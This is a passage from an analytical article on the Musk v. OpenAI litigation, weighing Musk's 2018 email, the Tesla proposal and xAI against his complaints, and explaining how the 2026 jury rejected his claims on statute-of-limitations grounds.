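| OpenAI should share its technology | No view | Yes, unless safety prevents it | Yes, for the most part |
| No large company should control AGI | No view, but regrets Google's lead | Yes | Yes |

Musk asserted only the first of these claims in the email. He made a similar claim in the federal complaint, writing that Google's lead in 2015 left a new for-profit company "zero chance of success" unless it had some special way to stand out. He used OpenAI's hopeless position in 2018 as a reason to find more money, and in 2024 to explain why Altman and Brockman would have wanted to pose as a charity.

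In March 2024, OpenAI used the email in a longer argument. It said that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, that nobody, "especially Elon", thought the nonprofit could raise that much, and that both OpenAI and Musk had recognised that they needed a for-profit. The email supports only the claim about cost. OpenAI's evidence on donations is Musk's "run to the hills" remark in Brockman's notes.

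Musk's side can reply that he still saw donations as an option in January 2018, when he wrote that one path for OpenAI was "a major increase in funds donated". Brockman answered that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". The exchange shows that neither man had given up on the nonprofit, though by the next day Musk had settled on Tesla as the only path. It doesn't show that donations could have paid for what Musk wanted in December 2018. Even $2 billion a year would have been 40 times what donors gave the nonprofit in 2018.

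The email doesn't logically contradict the complaints, because even if OpenAI needed investors, it could still have kept the nonprofit in charge, published its research and refused to give Microsoft an exclusive licence. The problem is practical. Investors who put in billions expect revenue, and Musk himself argued in both complaints that OpenAI and Microsoft could not make a fortune from GPT-4 if they gave it away. Meta has released powerful models for anyone to download, but it had advertising profits to pay for them. Musk never explained how OpenAI could have attracted billions from investors while giving away its best work.

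Musk had also been less committed to openness than he later claimed. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI cites the exchange as proof that he never expected it to open-source AGI.

The full email helps Musk more than the part OpenAI quoted in the body of its post. Sutskever worried that someone unscrupulous might use published work to build unsafe AI, which falls within the safety exception in Musk's version of the agreement. Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the best recruitment strategy for the time being, which fits Musk's later claim that openness was a hook. But Musk read that and agreed with it, so he can hardly say the founders hid it from him. Two years later he called Karpathy's analysis "exactly right", including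 the point that OpenAI's open research was helping Google for free.

Musk's demands in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the email. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026), he asked the court that April to undo OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and restore OpenAI's status as a nonprofit research organisation. If he meant the 2019 arrangement, which allowed outside investment under a nonprofit's control, OpenAI could perhaps still have raised the money it needed. If he meant a lab funded by donations, he was asking the court to return OpenAI, which by then expected to spend $50 billion a year on computing, to the position he had called hopeless in 2018.

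### Tesla, xAI and the former employees

The Tesla plan is a bigger problem for Musk than the email. It would have put OpenAI inside a listed company that he ran, with no nonprofit in charge. Earlier, in September 2017, when the founders were thinking of buying the chipmaker Cerebras through Tesla, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission".

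In the federal complaint, Musk wrote that he had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla to fund OpenAI while keeping it "in good hands". "Briefly toyed" understates how firmly he had backed the plan in 2018. "In good hands" also suggests that he objected less to corporate control of OpenAI when the corporation was Tesla, his own company.

Musk could answer that he only proposed the Tesla idea to the other founders, who turned it down, whereas he accuses them of breaking a promise behind his back. That is a reasonable defence of his contract claim, since the parties to an agreement can always propose changes. It works less well for the charitable trust claim, because if the nonprofit's assets belonged to a public purpose, as Musk argues, he and the other founders had no right to hand them to Tesla either.

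Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up its public benefit status by May 2024, while the state suit was still pending. That month, xAI announced it had raised $6 billion from investors, so Musk was evidently following the funding advice he had given OpenAI.

It matters little legally that Musk's own AI company, xAI, was for-profit, because it took no charitable donations and so had no donors to betray. But Musk had also argued in the state complaint that AGI posed "a particularly acute and noxious danger" in the hands of a closed, for-profit company like Google. xAI released its first Grok model for anyone to download in March 2024, which made it more open than OpenAI at the time. It was still a for-profit company racing to build AGI, so Musk's general warning applies to it almost as well as to Google.

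Musk's inconsistency doesn't settle whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Chan and colleagues quoted the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser, who called the capture of a nonprofit for profit "a real concern" but doubted that Musk was the right person to raise it. Twelve former OpenAI employees raised the same concern in a brief in the federal case in April 2025, when OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control over the business. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that this control was essential to the mission, and had used it to recruit people.

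The brief supports only part of Musk's case. Its signatories, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, objected to removing the nonprofit's control, not to raising money from investors. That is close to Musk's position in the state complaint, but it does not support the claim that the founders planned a fraud in 2015. At least one signatory had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but none had tried to take control of OpenAI or merge it into a company of their own. Less than a month after the brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

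## How did Musk's early knowledge of OpenAI's plans count in court?

Musk's letters could hurt him in court without contradicting his complaints. The law gives people a limited time to sue, often counted from when they knew or should have known of the wrong. The more Musk knew about OpenAI's plans in 2018 and 2019, the easier it was to argue that he should have sued long before 2024. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

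### The deadlines

Three claims reached the jury. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly at his expense. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026) sets out the time limits that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors to apply:

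| Claim | Time limit | Date Musk sued | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Three years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Musk had sued too late if he knew or should have known before the cut-off that he had a claim. He sent Altman his "bait and switch" text in October 2022, after all three cut-off dates. But Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk had tweeted in September 2020 that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, both before the earliest of those dates.

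Both sides had an awkward case to make. The defendants argued that they had done nothing wrong, but also that Musk should have noticed any wrong years earlier. Musk had to explain why a for-profit company, an exclusive licence and two Microsoft investments had not alarmed him enough to sue. This was harder because he had called the 2019 company the first step in a scheme in his federal complaint. His claim in the state complaint, that OpenAI kept its promise until 2023, would have suited the deadlines for suing much better.

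### From the state suit to the trial

After withdrawing the state suit and filing the federal one, Musk asked the court in November 2024 for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit while the case went on. Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing in February 2025 that his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. She refused the injunction in March but offered an early trial on part of the case.

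On 1 May 2025 she dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let those of fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that in August she permanently dismissed three more claims, including the two under RICO.

The August ruling also let OpenAI (2025) pursue the counterclaims it had filed in April. OpenAI accused Musk of trying to destroy it through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. Musk and a group of investors had made the bid, worth about $97 billion, that February.

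In January 2026 the judge refused to decide the case for OpenAI and Microsoft without a trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her finding that Musk had "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing. She rejected his claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because he had no contract-like relationship with the company. She found the fraud claim strong enough for trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a Day of Reckoning in the tort lawsuit* (2026), but it was not one of the three claims the jury considered.

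Gonzalez Rogers had moved those three claims ahead of the rest because of their public importance, leaving Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later. Shortly before the trial, she split it into a liability phase and a remedies phase and limited the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reported. She would decide any remedies herself. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April, and Musk testified from 28 to 30 April.

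### The 2018 term sheet

The most direct evidence that Musk knew of the for-profit plan early was the term sheet Altman sent him in 2018. The four-page document described a structure meant to raise $10 billion. Musk testified that he had not read the fine print. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that this differed from Musk's earlier sworn testimony about how much he had read.

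Not reading a document is a poor defence when the test includes what someone should have known. Musk had recently co-chaired the board and was still donating, and the term sheet was only four pages long. But it opened by putting the mission ahead of profit, so someone who read only the beginning could have been reassured. Musk could also have thought the plan it described was acceptable. He could have known that OpenAI meant to take investors' money without knowing that it would misuse a charity's assets.

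Zilis wrote to Musk in 2018 about the plan to cap investors' returns, so he could have learned of it without reading the fine print. This makes it harder to believe that he missed the main idea.

The term sheet also affects how we should read the December email. Piedmont Exedra dates the term sheet only to 2018, but Musk wrote the email on 26 December, with five days of the year left, so he almost certainly had the term sheet by then. When he told OpenAI's leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he had probably already received a plan to raise $10 billion from investors. He may have doubted that the plan would work or, as his testimony implies, given it little attention. The exact date does not matter for the deadlines, since any day in 2018 was more than two years before the earliest cut-off.

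### The investments of 2019 and 2021

Savitt asked Musk why he had not objected to the investments in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019 and 2021. Musk answered that the company had capped investors' returns, which he considered compatible with a charitable mission. He said that whether a capped profit was acceptable "depends on how high the cap is", since a high enough cap is no limit at all. NTD's *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quotes him testifying that a small for-profit subsidiary was fine "so long as the tail didn't wag the dog".

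This position is coherent and close to the one he took in his state complaint, but he could have applied the first test in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the cap. If a cap of 100 times an investor's money was too high, Musk had reason to complain then. Otherwise, he needed something other than the size of the cap to explain what went wrong.

The 2021 investment is weaker evidence against him because Microsoft and OpenAI kept it secret until January 2023, so Musk could not have learned of it from the news before any of the cut-offs. He might have heard about it privately. Zilis was on OpenAI's board in 2021 and presumably knew about the deal, but that doesn't show she told him.

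### The tweet about Microsoft

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, based much of his defence on Musk's tweet of 24 September 2020 about Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3. He first had Musk confirm his earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant, then showed the jury the tweet. Musk said he had meant it, but that Altman later reassured him OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and was free to release its technology. Cohen had Musk confirm the tweet's date and asked no further questions.

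The tweet is better evidence than the term sheet because Musk wrote it himself, in public, about the conduct he later sued over, and nearly a year before the earliest cut-off. His explanation is still plausible, since a donor who worries about a deal and then accepts a founder's assurances has not necessarily discovered a breach. But if only Altman's word reassured him, a jury could reasonably think he should have checked, especially as Musk now says Altman deceived him from the start.

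### What Musk says changed

Musk testified that he realised what had happened in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. According to FindLaw, he reasoned that Microsoft would not invest that much unless it expected a large financial return, and concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury in closing that this deal was a "horse of a different color" from the earlier ones. Musk said that the defendants "stole the charity" and "looted the museum" with the deal.

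His reasoning about Microsoft's motives also applies to the $1 billion it invested in 2019, since few companies spend that much without expecting a return. Musk's argument about the terms was stronger. Molo's side said the 2023 deal gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits, Piedmont Exedra reported. They also pointed to equity for insiders, including a stake for Brockman now worth $30 billion. Musk could not have sued over these terms in 2021 because nobody had agreed to them yet.

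The timing dispute depended on which act counted as the alleged wrong. If it was setting up a for-profit company and tying it to Microsoft, Musk had known of it for years, but if it was the 2023 deal, he sued in time. OpenAI took the first view and told the court that Musk knew of its for-profit plans as early as 2018 and sued only once he had become a competitor.

In closing, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said jurors should discount Musk's complaints because he had joined many discussions about a for-profit before leaving the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Those discussions are weak evidence about timing, because in 2017 there was no for-profit to sue over. They are more relevant to whether he ever gave money on the condition that OpenAI avoid one.

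Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on 11 May that Musk had never told him of any concern that Microsoft's investments broke a commitment. This helped Microsoft argue that it had not knowingly assisted a breach. The testimony could help either side on the deadline, because Musk's silence might mean that he knew about the investments and accepted them, or that he had not yet seen anything wrong.

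### The December email at trial

A copy of the December email came out with the trial documents, but Piedmont Exedra's accounts of Musk's cross-examination and the main arguments do not mention it. The parties put hundreds of exhibits into evidence, so it is unclear whether or how either side presented the email to the jury.

The December 2018 email would have been minor evidence on whether Musk missed the deadlines for suing. He wrote in it that OpenAI needed billions, which doesn't show whether he knew of a breach. OpenAI could have used the email together with later events. Three months after Musk told OpenAI that hundreds of millions would not be enough, he received a draft announcing a company that could take investors' money, and four months after that Microsoft committed $1 billion. He was better placed than almost anyone to understand why OpenAI wanted investors and how much it would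 ask of them.

### The verdict

The jury began deliberating on Monday 18 May and returned a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limits, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors ticked "yes" on question 1, whether the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust, and on question 3, whether it barred the claim for unjust enrichment. The form's instructions were then to skip all the other questions.

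mutesatechlink's *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) gives more detail on the first question. Jurors had to ask whether Musk ought to have realised, before 5 August 2021, that OpenAI was using its resources for purposes other than its mission, or was setting up a for-profit affiliate. If that is an accurate summary, the draft of March 2019 comes close to settling the second part on its own, since Altman had sent him the announcement of exactly such an affiliate. No juror had explained the verdict when the article appeared, so we don't know which evidence persuaded them, or whether they thought Musk actually knew or only should have.

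The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim for breach of trust, so the jury never had to decide whether Musk's tweet had started the limitations period for the Microsoft claim.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers, who was free to disagree with the jury, accepted its verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, adding that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). She also ended the second phase, on remedies, which she had already begun hearing and in which Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion.

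### The appeal

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) implies that he had already appealed, but the article reports only the announcement. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that Molo would ask the judge for permission to appeal without waiting for the remaining claims and counterclaims. These reports do not make clear whether Musk has since filed the appeal.

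Musk would probably find it difficult to win an appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and when a claimant should have known of a wrong is largely a question of fact. The judge suggested that Musk might face an uphill battle, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jury was advisory, so an appeal would be about the judge's own findings of fact, which federal rules require her to make. Shari Diamond, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), said that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the judge would issue a written ruling. Musk's most promising argument is probably that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own deadline. To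 reject it, the court would need to find that the deal continued conduct he already knew about, or that it was not a breach.

The rule exists because people build on arrangements that nobody has challenged, and undoing them later can do far more harm than the original wrong. Between 2019 and 2024, OpenAI's investors put in billions of dollars and its staff accepted equity on the understanding that the structure was lawful. "Technicality" therefore undersells the reason for the rule, though Musk is right that he did not lose on the merits.

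### What the jury left undecided

The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers had told jurors that a gift to a charity can create one if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Her example of a specific purpose was money given to a hospital for research on a particular disease. Musk said he gave $38 million specifically for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and enrich nobody. OpenAI said the money was for general support.

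Musk's claim that he gave for a specific purpose was probably the weakest part of his case. Safe AI for humanity's benefit was roughly the nonprofit's whole purpose, so a gift for that purpose looks much like a general gift to the organization. Open source was a more specific purpose, but Musk had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science forever.

The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI broke any such trust. OpenAI's main answer was that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is worth about $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. That is a good reply to the charge that someone stole the charity's money, but a weaker one if the trust required open, noncommercial research, because a charity can grow rich by doing something its donors ruled out.

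Musk's best evidence of bad faith was a line in Brockman's private notes from 2017, about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI did not create its for-profit company until more than a year later, and Brockman was writing about what it would be wrong to say. The judge thought the evidence strong enough to put before a jury. The jurors heard three weeks of testimony, but because of their answers on the deadlines, they never had to decide whom to believe. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" and had forfeited any right to relief by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.
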